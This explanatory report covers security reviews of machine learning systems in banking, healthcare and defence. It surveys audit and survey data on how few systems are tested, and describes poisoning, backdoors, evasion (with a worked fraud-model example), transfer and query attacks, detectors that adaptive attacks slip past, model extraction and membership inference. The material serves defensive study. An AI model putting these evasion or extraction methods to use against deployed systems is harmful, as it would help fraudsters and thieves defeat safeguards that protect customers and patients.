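# Security gaps in machine learning systems used in finance, healthcare and defence, and why organisations do not examine them

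## What is a security review of a machine learning system?

A machine learning (ML) system is a model trained on data, together with the data pipeline, software, interfaces and people around it. Banks use ML systems to stop fraudulent payments, hospitals use them to read scans, and armed forces use them to identify objects in imagery. Language models, which produce text, are ML systems too. A security review is a structured search, before or after deployment, for ways an adversary could misuse or damage such a system. It covers the attack surface, which is every point where an adversary can influence the system or extract something from it.

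Every deployed ML system has roughly the same parts. Somebody collects data and, in many applications, labels each record with the correct answer. A training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs fit those answers. The organisation stores the weights in a file. Serving software loads the file and provides an interface that takes in a new case and returns an output. That output informs a decision, which a program or a person carries out. Monitoring tracks how the decisions turn out, and the cases often become the next round of training data.

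### A payment-fraud model, part by part

*Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes five layers of control that a bank can use against card fraud. Terminal checks and blocking rules act within milliseconds, before the payment is authorised. Scoring rules and a trained model follow in near real time and can block the card to prevent further fraud. According to the Handbook's *Introduction*, a risk score usually takes less than a second. Human investigators are the last layer, and they usually have to contact the customer to confirm a fraud, which can take days or weeks.

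A reviewer would start with the data. The bank trains its model on past payments labelled as fraud or genuine, so the reviewer asks who can add a record and who decides its label. The bank's data staff could relabel records if they have write access to the store. Anybody with a card can also add records by making payments, and a fraud that nobody catches is recorded as genuine. The master's thesis *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Ventura, 2022) describes how an adversary can exploit periodic retraining by making such payments on purpose. This attack, called poisoning, gives the fraudster a future model that tolerates the fraudulent pattern.

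Researchers disagree about how practical it is to poison a fraud detector's training data. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), one of whom works for the payments company Worldline, consider it extremely hard even for many fraudsters working in parallel, because a production system handles so many payments each day (*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*). Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) tried poisoning several fraud detectors using two real bank datasets, and report in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* that it worked even when the attacker knew very little about the target. The objection about payment volume has no experiment to support it, and the poisoning tests used real bank data but not a live bank's system. A sensible reviewer would use the bank's own figures to estimate what share of the training set one gang could plausibly supply.

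The reviewer next asks who can change the training code, the libraries it calls and any ready-made model the bank started from. Insiders and suppliers could interfere with these, and an outside firm that does the training has the best opportunity. They could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In a fraud model, the trigger might be an odd combination of amount and merchant that the model always lets through.

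The reviewer also makes more familiar checks on the stored file of weights: who can read it, who can replace it, and whether the serving software verifies it before loading it. Someone who can replace the file can install their own model. With a copy of a fraud model, an attacker can work out in their own time which payments it would pass. *Foe for Fraud* (2025), a study of credit card fraud models, describes how an attacker who knows the parameters or the decision boundary makes small changes to a fraudulent payment until its score falls below the threshold.

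An adversary who attacks through the interface needs no more access than a customer has. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fraudster with a stolen card and represents a payment as x = (x_c, x_k, x_u). The fraudster chooses x_c, such as the amount, and knows x_k, such as the card number, but cannot change it. The fraudster cannot see x_u, because the bank computes it from the past transactions of the card and the terminal. The system accepts the payment, f(x) = 0, only if both the hand-written rules and the trained model accept it. Otherwise it blocks the payment, f(x) = 1.

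A fraudster who can test a fraud detection system only by making real payments may lose the card when a test fails. An attacker on an image classifier can usually try many inputs before committing to one. But the fraudster doesn't need to look innocent to a person, because investigators see only the few payments that the system ranks as most suspicious. Some attackers might avoid these tests by training a substitute model and using the payments that fool it against the real system, as Carminati, Santini and colleagues do in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues doubt that many fraudsters could get the labelled payment data this requires.

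The reviewer asks how many attempts one card or device gets, and whether a refusal tells the fraudster only that the payment was declined or also gives a reason or a score. The reviewer also asks whether a payment that fools the model would still trigger a rule, which can't be learned by testing the model alone. The fraudster here is attempting evasion, which means altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. With enough queries, an outsider might also copy the model's behaviour or learn whose records were used to train it.

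The bank uses the model's score to decide whether to block a transaction. A member of staff who can raise the threshold or exempt a merchant can let fraud through without attacking the model. An outsider can provoke false alarms, a form of denial of service that Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues include in their account of threats. The bank then blocks honest customers, and real frauds may sit lower in the investigators' queue. The reviewer therefore checks who may change the settings and what happens when alerts arrive faster than people can read them.

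A security review should also check whether the bank would notice any of this. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) examines 2,880 annotated payment histories, including some in which people changed cards or timing to get past risk controls. In one cluster, made up mostly of such histories, 95.6% of the adjustments after a rejection stayed at the same merchant, with a median gap of 4.8 minutes. Outside the area around the cluster, the figures were 70.7% and 22.8 hours. In one history, the next attempt after a rejection used a new card on the same device and internet address, and after a second rejection both the card and device changed but the address stayed the same. A monitor that tracks each card separately would record these as a few unrelated refusals. The paper also describes accounts that build up routine-looking activity before misuse, which a monitor tuned to rapid retries would probably miss. The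 histories come from an annotated sample, so they illustrate these patterns but don't show how common they are.

### Why an ordinary security test misses some of this

Conventional software security developed to deal with mistakes in code. *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, a 2020 Microsoft paper by Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, describes how the CodeRed worm of 2001 exploited an error in a single line of Microsoft's web server software. In response, the company built routine checks into its development process. Some tools now in common use search source code for patterns that break coding rules, without running the code.

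A flaw in a fraud model may not be in any line of its code. Suppose that small grocery payments in the early evening were almost never fraudulent in the training data. The model learns to let them through, and a fraudster who discovers this makes many of them. The code that runs the model works exactly as its programmers intended. The flaw is in what the model learned, which exists only as a pattern across a large set of numbers called weights. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, lists the limited meaning of source code among the main differences between ML and traditional software. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write that an organisation can often audit open-source software but may be unable to find flaws in a downloaded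 model's weights in the same way.

Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but to change learned behaviour, the bank has to retrain the model or add a rule outside it. Either step can alter how the system treats honest customers.

An ordinary security test is still necessary, because stealing a model file from a badly protected server is a conventional break-in. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies, but they write that managing the security of AI systems will take both conventional and AI-specific practices. A bank that has tested only its servers, or only whether its model can be fooled, has had a partial review.

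### Exercises that can pass for a security review

Model validation comes closest. It checks that a model is accurate and suited to its purpose on ordinary data, with no adversary assumed. The bank's validators might run the fraud model on last year's payments, then count the frauds it catches and the honest customers it blocks. But the people behind last year's frauds were not adapting to this model, so the result is weak evidence about somebody who does. High accuracy can even mislead, since systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse on robustness to attack, as Vassilev and colleagues report. (Banks carry out validation under a wider set of rules and routines called model risk management.)

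A bias audit compares a model's errors between groups of people, for instance whether it wrongly blocks the cards of one nationality more often than those of another. It can be done without considering attackers. Changes that make a model harder to fool sometimes make its treatment of groups less equal, so acting on a security review can worsen the results of a bias audit.

Privacy assessments check whether the bank may hold the payment data, who sees it and how long the bank keeps it. They overlap with a security review on membership inference, in which an outsider uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given person's record was in the training set. Vassilev and colleagues note that privacy attacks may work even on models trained with cryptographic methods that kept the data confidential. An assessor who looked only at the database would miss this risk.

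Compliance checklists record whether required documents and controls exist, so their usefulness depends on what they list. Appel reviewed the literature on ML documentation and found that existing standards for describing models and datasets leave security out. A bank could therefore truthfully tick "model documented" without having written anything about attackers.

### Authorisation to operate and red-teaming

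In the US government, a security assessment leads to a formal decision called a *security authorization to operate*. NIST's glossary defines this as the official management decision of a senior federal official to let an information system run and to explicitly accept the risk, based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls. According to NIST's guide to the procedure (2021), a system must have a valid authorisation before it starts or continues operating.

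The official who authorises a system to operate accepts a risk and does not certify that the system has no weaknesses. How much of the model the decision covers depends on the controls and on what the assessors tried. The definition of an authorisation applies to information systems in general, and an assessment could cover accounts, networks and servers without anyone trying to deceive the model. An authorisation to operate is therefore not good evidence that anyone has attacked the model.

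In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system as an adversary would. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe it as the work of an independent security team that may use any means. In their account, developers who map out the threats to their own system estimate how much damage an attack would do to the business, and the red team helps to assess how likely an attack is. For the fraud model, the bank might give testers a fixed number of cards and a week, then count the payments that pass.

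"Red-teaming" also has a looser sense. Vassilev and colleagues use it in their glossary for any structured testing effort to find flaws in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour and possible misuse. A company that has "red-teamed" its chatbot may only have checked whether it produces offensive text. Even a thorough exercise has limits, because widely used ML algorithms lack the kind of security proof that cryptographers can often give. Vassilev and colleagues think adversarial testing can close off many routes of attack and raise the effort an attacker needs, but organisations that trust models with high-stakes decisions may also need other safeguards.

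### Which attacks count, and where to look them up

This report covers attacks on an organisation's own ML systems, such as a criminal using a generated face to get past a bank's face-recognition check. It does not cover the use of AI against other targets, such as a criminal using a language model to write a convincing email to a bank clerk.

Accidental failures are also outside the scope of a security review. For example, a fraud model trained on last year's payments gets worse as customers change their habits, even with no adversary involved. Vassilev and colleagues and Siva Kumar and colleagues both exclude such failures. Accidental failures are harder to distinguish from attacks in a live system than on paper, because a rise in missed fraud looks much the same in the monthly figures whether shopping habits changed or somebody found a gap in the model.

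Two public catalogues list the attacks. One is the NIST taxonomy, last updated in March 2025, which mainly supplies a shared vocabulary. It covers predictive systems, such as the fraud model, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots. Within each group, it sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. Each class of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, so that contracts and test reports can refer to it unambiguously. The taxonomy is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.

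MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs the other, called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for a searchable collection of ML attacks, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of conventional attacks. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK and intends it for threat assessments and internal red-teaming, so its entries describe what an attacker does and include case studies. ATLAS is growing quickly, and MITRE (2026) credits a single project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 new case studies. Part of that work concerned AI agents, which are language models that can act through software tools. A third-party copy of the MITRE ATLAS data from May 2026 lists 101 techniques, compared with 66 in September 2025, though the two counts may treat sub-techniques differently.

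Since September 2025, MITRE ATLAS has also graded each technique by the evidence behind it (*Updates*, 2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. A reviewer with one week to examine the fraud model could reasonably begin with the realized techniques. However, an attack that a bank never noticed or never disclosed does not raise a technique's grade.

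## How many organisations review the security of their machine learning systems?

No reliable figure exists for the share of ML systems that have had a security review in finance, healthcare, defence or the economy as a whole. Published figures range from about one in ten to nearly two in three, partly because an auditor checked whether individual uses of AI had formal authorisation, while survey researchers asked executives whether their organisation had a review process. The auditor's figure is more reliable, but it covers only one government department.

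### An audit of 82 uses of AI

Published audits that examine an organisation's AI systems one at a time are rare, so the audit of the US Department of Agriculture is useful here even though the department is outside finance, healthcare and defence. US law requires federal agencies to keep an inventory of their AI "use cases", meaning the specific purposes they use AI for. This gave the department's inspector general, its independent watchdog, a list to check. The department uses AI to identify supply chain risks, estimate corn and soybean yields and make recommendations on permits, according to Government Executive's *USDA is using AI, but doesn't have the required controls* (2026).

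The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) examined all 82 AI use cases that the department had listed as operational in its 2024 inventory. Of these, 73 had started operating without an authorisation to operate and did not appear in the department's central security records. The other nine had an authorisation, but the department had not kept the required documents for two of them, leaving seven of the 82 (just under 9%) with both.

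The department's 2014 rules require an authorisation for every IT system, including cloud services and systems that contractors provide, so the 73 use cases breached those rules. The department's technology office agreed with the finding. The inspectors attributed the breach to an implementation process that prioritised AI adoption over security and governance.

The inspectors also picked eight use cases that seemed likely to significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. When they asked for the assessments of whether each one was "high-impact" under White House budget office rules, they found that the technology office had not carried out or documented them as required. The inspectors chose the eight by judgement, so the result can't be generalised to the other 74. But without these assessments, a department will struggle to tell which of its systems could do the most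 harm and decide which to test first.

A system without an authorisation may still have been examined. The people who built it may have tested it without seeking the formal decision, or a supplier may have tested it. In its reply, the technology office promised a risk assessment where one is needed and none exists from another source, such as FedRAMP. FedRAMP is a government-wide programme that assesses cloud services so that agencies don't each have to do the whole assessment themselves. Some of the 73 unauthorised use cases may run on services it has assessed, but the inspectors don't say how many. Several use cases can also share one system, so the 73 may involve fewer than 73 systems.

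The nine authorisations also do not show that anyone tried to deceive the models. The share of the department's AI that testers have attacked could be higher or lower than 11%. The audit shows only that a large organisation was running most of its listed AI without the approval its written rule required for every system.

### What executives told the World Economic Forum

The survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) has a far wider reach. It asked whether the respondent's organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them. The share who said yes rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition, when 40% reported periodic reviews and 24% a single assessment. Roughly a third had no process.

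The World Economic Forum received 873 survey responses between 25 August and 1 October 2025 and kept 804, from 92 countries, after checking the respondents' qualifications. The 804 respondents included 316 chief information security officers, 105 chief executives and 123 other top executives, as well as academics, people from civil society and public-sector security leaders. Each response counts equally in the result, whether it comes from an academic answering for a university or a security chief answering for a bank.

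The sample probably leans towards organisations that already take security seriously. The bodies that the World Economic Forum thanks for contributing to the survey include the Cloud Security Alliance and ISC2, an association of security professionals, and people who come to a survey through such bodies are unlikely to be typical. There is also a commercial interest. The consultancy Accenture collaborated on the report, according to Board Agenda's *The Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, and the partners of the Forum's cybersecurity centre include IBM, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products. That interest probably doesn't explain the rise from 37% to 64%, since alarming figures would presumably help sell more security products.

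The Forum does not say whether it surveyed the same organisations each year, so a change in respondents could explain part of the rise. At 27 percentage points, the rise is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Many organisations may well have introduced a review process during the year, which is quicker than examining the systems they already run.

The Forum breaks down answers to this question by how resilient respondents considered their own organisation, rather than by sector or size. Regular reviews of AI tools were reported by 71% of respondents in "highly resilient" organisations and 20% in "insufficiently resilient" ones. The same person rated the organisation's resilience and reported on its reviews, so a generally optimistic executive would answer both questions favourably.

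Insufficient resilience was more common in the public sector (23%) than in the private sector (11%), and small organisations reported it twice as often as large ones. If the link between resilience and AI reviews holds within each group, public bodies and small organisations review their AI less often. These figures don't separate banks from hospitals or armed forces. The Bank of England has surveyed financial firms about AI, but its results don't cover healthcare or defence.

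### What organisations reported after a breach

IBM's annual study of data breaches uses more specific questions but surveys only organisations that have had a breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews. IBM, which sells security products, sponsors the study, analyses the data and publishes the results. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) draws on 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations, and the 2026 edition on 3,558 interviews at 602. The table gives the main AI figures. Those for 2026 come from Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a detailed analysis of that year's edition.

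| Finding among organisations that had a data breach | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a security incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Of those, lacked proper access controls on AI | 97% | 92% |
| Had no finished policy for governing AI | 63% | 68% |
| Reported an incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Regularly audited for unapproved AI (2025: only those with a policy) | 34% | 29% |
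| Carried out adversarial testing (2025: only those with a policy) | 22% | 25% |

The 97% applies only to the organisations that had an AI-related incident, which were 13% of the 600, or about 78. Access controls, such as passwords and limits on who may use a model, are only one part of what a security review would examine.

In the 2026 edition, only 40% of all breached organisations applied access controls to their AI models and data, according to Emerging Europe. The share without them, 60%, is well below the 92% among organisations with an AI-related incident, which fits the idea that weak controls make such incidents more likely. But the two questions were worded differently, and people who have just had an incident may judge their controls more harshly.

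Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is the item closest to a real security test. In 2025, 22% of organisations with an AI policy reported doing it, but only 37% had a policy, so this is about 8% of the whole sample. If the 2026 figure of 25% also covers only organisations with a policy, which were a smaller group that year, it too comes to about 8%, and the apparent increase disappears. Organisations without a policy may also test their models, so the share could be higher. Another chart in the 2025 report gives 23%, apparently among organisations whose breach involved an AI model. Together, these figures suggest that between a twelfth and a quarter of the breached organisations surveyed claimed to attack their own models.

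IBM's report says that 63% of organisations have no AI governance policies, and a few pages later that 87% have no policies or processes to mitigate AI risk. It does not reconcile the two figures, which is a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

The researchers acknowledge that their sample was not scientific, so margins of error do not apply, and that the sample probably over-represents organisations with mature security programmes. They did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did, and an organisation that never noticed its breach could not take part.

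The study has little data on finance, healthcare or defence. Financial firms made up 14% of the 2025 sample, or about 84 organisations. Hospitals and clinics made up 2%, or about 12, too few to estimate a rate for healthcare. The public sector made up 7%, and the study has no separate category for defence.

### From having a process to running a test

Suppose that since last January, a bank has required anyone who wants to deploy an AI tool to fill in a form and have the security team sign it. The bank's fraud model has been running for six years, so it never went through this process. The security team approved a new chatbot after reading the supplier's answers to a questionnaire. If a survey asks the bank's security chief whether it has a process for assessing AI tools before deployment, the chief can truthfully answer yes, even though nobody has tried to fool either system.

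In both surveys, organisations that assessed risks outnumbered those that ran tests or exercises by more than two to one. Among the organisations with an AI policy in IBM's 2025 study, about four in five had some process for assessing the risk of evasion, but only 22% did adversarial testing. The World Economic Forum asked about suppliers in general, and found that two-thirds of organisations assessed the maturity of their suppliers' security, but only 27% simulated incidents or practised recovering from them with their partners.

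If the ratio in IBM's study also held in the Forum's sample, where 64% of organisations have a process, about 18% of organisations there would attack their own AI tools to test them. This is a rough guess because the samples and questions differ, but it is a better starting point than assuming that all 64% test.

Respondents may also not know the answer. A chief executive is unlikely to know whether the data science team has ever attacked its own model, and a security chief may know the official process but not the exceptions to it. Their answers can overstate how much review happens, or understate it if a technical team ran good tests but never reported them to management. Interviews with staff closer to the systems, such as those Siva Kumar and colleagues held at 28 organisations in 2020, partly avoid this problem but cover too few organisations to give a rate.

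The phrase "AI tools" adds another uncertainty. One respondent may take it to mean the writing assistants the company buys for its staff, while another may take it to mean the model used to decide which payments to block. An organisation could review every assistant it buys without reviewing any of the models it built itself.

### Systems that nobody has listed

A review usually begins when somebody tells the security team that a system exists. This never happens with shadow AI, the AI tools that staff use without the organisation's approval or knowledge. Reco, which sells software to control such tools, reported that four in five AI tools in large enterprises ran without IT oversight (Lagonsin, 2026, *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds*). Reco based this figure partly on data from 62 companies.

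Even a careful audit gives a distorted result when systems are missing from the inventory. The Department of Agriculture compiles its inventory by asking the owners of AI use cases to report them once a year. The USDA Office of Inspector General could not verify that the list was complete or accurate. Nine authorisations among 82 use cases is 11%. If staff were also running 41 unreported use cases, none of them authorised, the share would be 7%. Unlisted systems are the least likely to have been reviewed, so an incomplete inventory will usually make the share of reviewed systems look higher than it is.

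Inventories also go out of date quickly. The inspectors worked from July 2025 to March 2026 but had to use the 2024 list, because the department did not publish its 2025 list until January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, covers inventories from 11 agencies. The number of AI use cases these agencies reported rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative ones rose from 32 to 282. Part of the increase may come from better reporting, but if the number of systems really doubles in a year, a complete list covers only half of them a year later.

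Organisations sometimes acquire AI without choosing to adopt it. The World Economic Forum points out that suppliers often add AI features through software updates, which makes the features harder to control, especially for organisations with few resources. A hospital might have approved its records software years ago and then receive a language model in the next release. A checklist that applies only to new purchases would miss that model. The Agriculture Department has promised both a checklist for all IT purchases and a procedure for checking already authorised systems for newly introduced AI.

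Few organisations check for unapproved AI. In IBM's 2026 study, 29% reported regular audits for it, while 43% reported an incident that involved it. A year earlier, 20% had reported such an incident, and a further 11% did not know whether they had had one. The rise may partly reflect organisations getting better at noticing these incidents.

### What a good measurement would be

A better study would take a random sample of live systems and check each one for a dated test report. Counting systems rather than organisations would prevent a bank with one tested model and forty untested ones from being recorded as a "yes". The researchers would need to see the report itself, because relying on a manager's word that it exists would have the same weakness as the surveys.

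Anyone sampling an organisation's machine learning systems would first need a list of them, and staff reports alone would not be enough. Emerging Europe suggests several ways to find unapproved tools, including network monitoring, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Comparing two independent lists gives an estimate of how many systems both have missed. Suppose that staff report 80 systems, 60 appear in network logs, and 40 are on both lists. Half of the systems that staff reported are therefore in the logs. If the logs also contain half of all systems, the total is about 120, while the two lists together contain only 100. The true number is probably higher, since a system that staff conceal may also be hard to see on the network.

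A sample of 100 systems would be enough for a rough estimate. If researchers drew them at random from a large population and found adequate reports for 30, the true share of systems with such reports would probably lie between 21% and 39%. Unlike the existing percentages, this estimate would have a known margin of error. Researchers could compare banks, hospitals and armed forces by drawing a separate sample for each.

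The researchers would also have to decide what counts as an adequate report. At a minimum, it should state which version of the model was tested, who tested it, which attacks they tried, which succeeded and what the organisation did about them. The date matters because models change. If a bank tested its fraud model in March and retrained it in June, the March report describes a model the bank no longer uses. Few outsiders could obtain these reports, so a regulator, an inspector general or an organisation's own internal auditors would probably have to do the study.

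## How can an attacker exploit a model through its inputs and outputs?

Evasion, model extraction, membership inference and model inversion all work through the inputs a model accepts and the outputs it returns. Evasion causes the model to return a wrong output, and model extraction produces a copy of the model. Membership inference reveals whether a given record was in the training data. Model inversion reconstructs features of that data, such as a face. Some versions of these attacks require a copy of the model, but others require only an ordinary user's access.

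### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Suppose that a fraudster wants to make a payment x that a bank's model would block. Let f(x) be the model's output and t the threshold for blocking. The fraudster looks for a change d such that

f(x) ≥ t, but f(x + d) < t, with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every feature i.

The budget e is the most that any one feature may change. It roughly represents the need to keep the altered input usable. For example, an image must still look normal, and a payment must still buy the goods.

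A bank's fraud model might have 100 features, each with a weight of 0.1. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). The bank blocks any payment with a fraud probability of 0.5 or above. A fraudster's payment has a score of 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62, so the bank blocks it. The fraudster then lowers every feature by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but all 100 together lower it by 1.0. The score falls to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, so the payment goes through.

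If the fraudster can change only five features, the same budget lowers the score by only 0.05. The probability falls from 0.62 to 0.61, and the bank still blocks the payment. To get below the threshold, the fraudster would have to change each of the five features by more than 1.0, over ten times the budget. For a linear model like this one, the largest possible shift in the score is e times the sum of the weights (ignoring their signs) of the features the attacker controls.

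A neural network has no single weight for each feature, but an attacker who has the model can compute its gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a slight change in each feature. Close to x, the gradient serves the same purpose as the weights of a linear model. Projected gradient descent, one of the standard attacks in the NIST taxonomy, repeatedly takes a step along the gradient and brings the input back within the budget. Researchers evaded linear spam filters as early as 2004, and two groups independently published gradient-based attacks in 2013.

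### What the attacker can change

An attacker who uploads an image file controls every pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so tiny changes can add up to a large shift in the model's output, as in the example with 100 features. The main constraint is that a person might notice the changes, if anyone looks at the image.

An attacker who can reach a model only through a camera has much less control over its input. *STROKE* (2026) describes an attack that adds small marks covering about 2% of an image. The attack changed the classifier's output for 99% of the digital images, but for only 46% after the researchers photographed them. They took every photograph from 20 cm away with no tilt, so the rate could well be lower for a moving camera, such as one on a military drone.

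An attacker controls only some of the fields in tabular data. A loan applicant can misstate their income but can't edit the credit bureau's records. Some combinations of values are also impossible, such as a card that is both Visa and Mastercard, or a monthly instalment that doesn't match the loan's size, interest rate and term. Attacks designed for images ignore these rules. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied one to records of network traffic, in which a group of columns encodes the state of a connection. One of these columns should be 1 and the rest 0, but the attack produced values as high as 247,739. A simple validity check would reject such a record, but a version of the attack that produced only valid categories took little extra time.

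Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much these rules matter. When they attacked a loan-default model without constraints and then discarded the invalid records, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When they built the instalment formula into the attack and changed only fields that a borrower could influence, they got 2,832.3 successful attacks against the same model with the same budget. A tester who used only the first method would have thought the model almost immune.

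Limiting the attacker to fields they could realistically change had the opposite effect on a model for online payments. Attacks that kept categories valid succeeded 93.7 times on average, but only 4.3 times once the researchers also froze the fields that a fraudster can't change. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to the fields each used. The loan model relied on fields that borrowers control, while much of the payment model's useful information came from fields that fraudsters don't control. The researchers define the attacker's budget as a statistical distance, so the results don't show what either attack would cost in money.

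Many studies of tabular attacks leave out some of these constraints. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2025 literature review, found that 33 of 53 studies considered which features can change. Only 13 also covered both the permitted values of each feature and the relationships between features.

Attackers who cannot tamper with a sensor's recording have to influence the physical signal, for instance by transmitting radio waves near a receiver. Because successive readings depend on each other, a falsified heart rate that jumped from 60 to 180 between two beats would look like a faulty sensor.

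### Attacking a model without its weights

An attacker who cannot obtain the model can train a substitute on similar data, find inputs that fool the substitute and try them on the real model. This method, called transfer, can work because models trained for the same task often learn similar decision boundaries.

Attacks designed against one model vary widely in how often they succeed against another. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested this with models that detect network intrusions. The three strongest attacks had median success rates of 82% to 88%, while others did worse and varied more between targets. Altering the features in a dataset is easier than producing working network traffic with those features, so rates like these may overstate the danger.

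Attacks transferred much less well in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025), a study of models that recognise people's activities from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. Almost no attacks transferred when the signal was 10,000 times as powerful as the attacker's change. When it was about three times as powerful, 14.5% transferred on one activity dataset and 22.1% on another. Even then, attempts to make a model mistake one person for a specific other person almost never transferred on one of the datasets for identifying people.

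The attacker can also query the real model. If the interface returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and noting how the score changes. If it returns only a decision, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the desired decision and move it towards the input they want to use, keeping the decision the same. According to the NIST taxonomy, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is still far too many for a fraudster who has to test with real payments.

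A model that resists query-based attacks can still be vulnerable to transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples built on other models. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports that one image model seemed perfectly robust to query-based attacks, but that transferred examples fooled it. A security review limited to query-based attacks would have passed this model.

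Defenders can look for many similar queries, which attackers usually send, or for an account whose queries often fall close to the decision boundary. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that similarity checks may also flag harmless inputs, such as consecutive stills from a security camera. Because attackers can adapt, a good detection rate against existing attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch new ones. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), a detector called Blacklight caught 95% to 100% of runs of older attacks but no runs of the paper's own attack, which varies its queries at random.

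### How well does adversarial training hold?

Many proposed defences against evasion have failed soon after publication. The NIST taxonomy describes how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and how Tramèr and colleagues later got around 13 defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Adversarial training has lasted better. The developer generates evasive inputs during training and adds them, correctly labelled, to the training data. This takes more computing time and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

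*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured that loss for 186 adversarially trained image models. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Its accuracy fell to 75.3% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Across four benchmarks, adversarially trained models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

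Accuracy on ordinary images is a poor basis for choosing between robust models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested several on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large and varied collection. Two models were almost equally accurate on unaltered images, at 75.3% and 75.0%, so model validation would have rated them as equals. Under attack, one model's accuracy fell to 38.8% and the other's to 53.6%.

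These figures apply only to changes within the limits tested. A sticker on a road sign is a different kind of attack because it changes a few pixels by a large amount. For tabular data, Zeng and colleagues found that adversarial training was the best defence for their neural network on the three datasets with realistic constraints. Clipping extreme values before scoring, which takes less computation, did not reliably help.

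### Model extraction

An attacker may copy a model to avoid paying for it or to prepare an evasion attack in private. The attacker sends the model many inputs, records the outputs and trains a new model to reproduce them. This requires query access and a supply of plausible inputs.

Detailed outputs make a model much easier to copy. In the linear example, anyone who receives the exact probability p can recover the score, because s = log(p / (1 − p)). Each query then gives one equation in 101 unknowns (the 100 weights and a constant), so 101 suitable queries reveal the whole model. An interface that returns only "block" or "accept" reveals far less per query.

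According to the NIST taxonomy, guaranteeing an equivalent copy of a neural network takes too much computation to be practical. Attackers rarely need one. *MISLEADER* (2025) counts an extraction as successful if the copy closely mimics the original on the inputs the attacker cares about, and *Caliber* (2026) notes that accurate copies can take few resources to make even when exact recovery is hard.

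Limiting queries makes copying harder, but an attacker can spread them across many accounts. The provider can also round or distort the scores. Rounding to one decimal place leaves most yes-or-no decisions unchanged, but a bank's investigators could no longer rank a payment scored 0.91 below one scored 0.94. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) treats this conflict between usefulness and security as a central difficulty. According to *Caliber*, existing distortion methods also need tuning for each model because their effect on a copy depends on the model's architecture. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's outputs, may help to prove a theft but do not prevent it.

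### Membership inference

A model is overfitted when it fits accidental details of its training records as well as general patterns. Its outputs tend to be more confident for those records than for new ones. If a fraud model gives most genuine grocery payments a fraud probability of about 3% but gives one of them 0.1%, that is a hint that the payment was in the training data. If everyone in a medical model's training data had the same disease, a similar hint could reveal a patient's diagnosis.

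Some records are easy for any model, so confidence alone is a poor guide to whether a record was in the training data. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which researchers widely treat as the strongest, corrects for this. The attacker trains many imitations of the target, called shadow models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group's outputs are closer to the real model's output. This requires the full record, the model's confidence scores and plenty of similar data. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes that LiRA works particularly well on rare or unusual records, but that it typically takes dozens of shadow models, which requires too much computation to be practical for large models.

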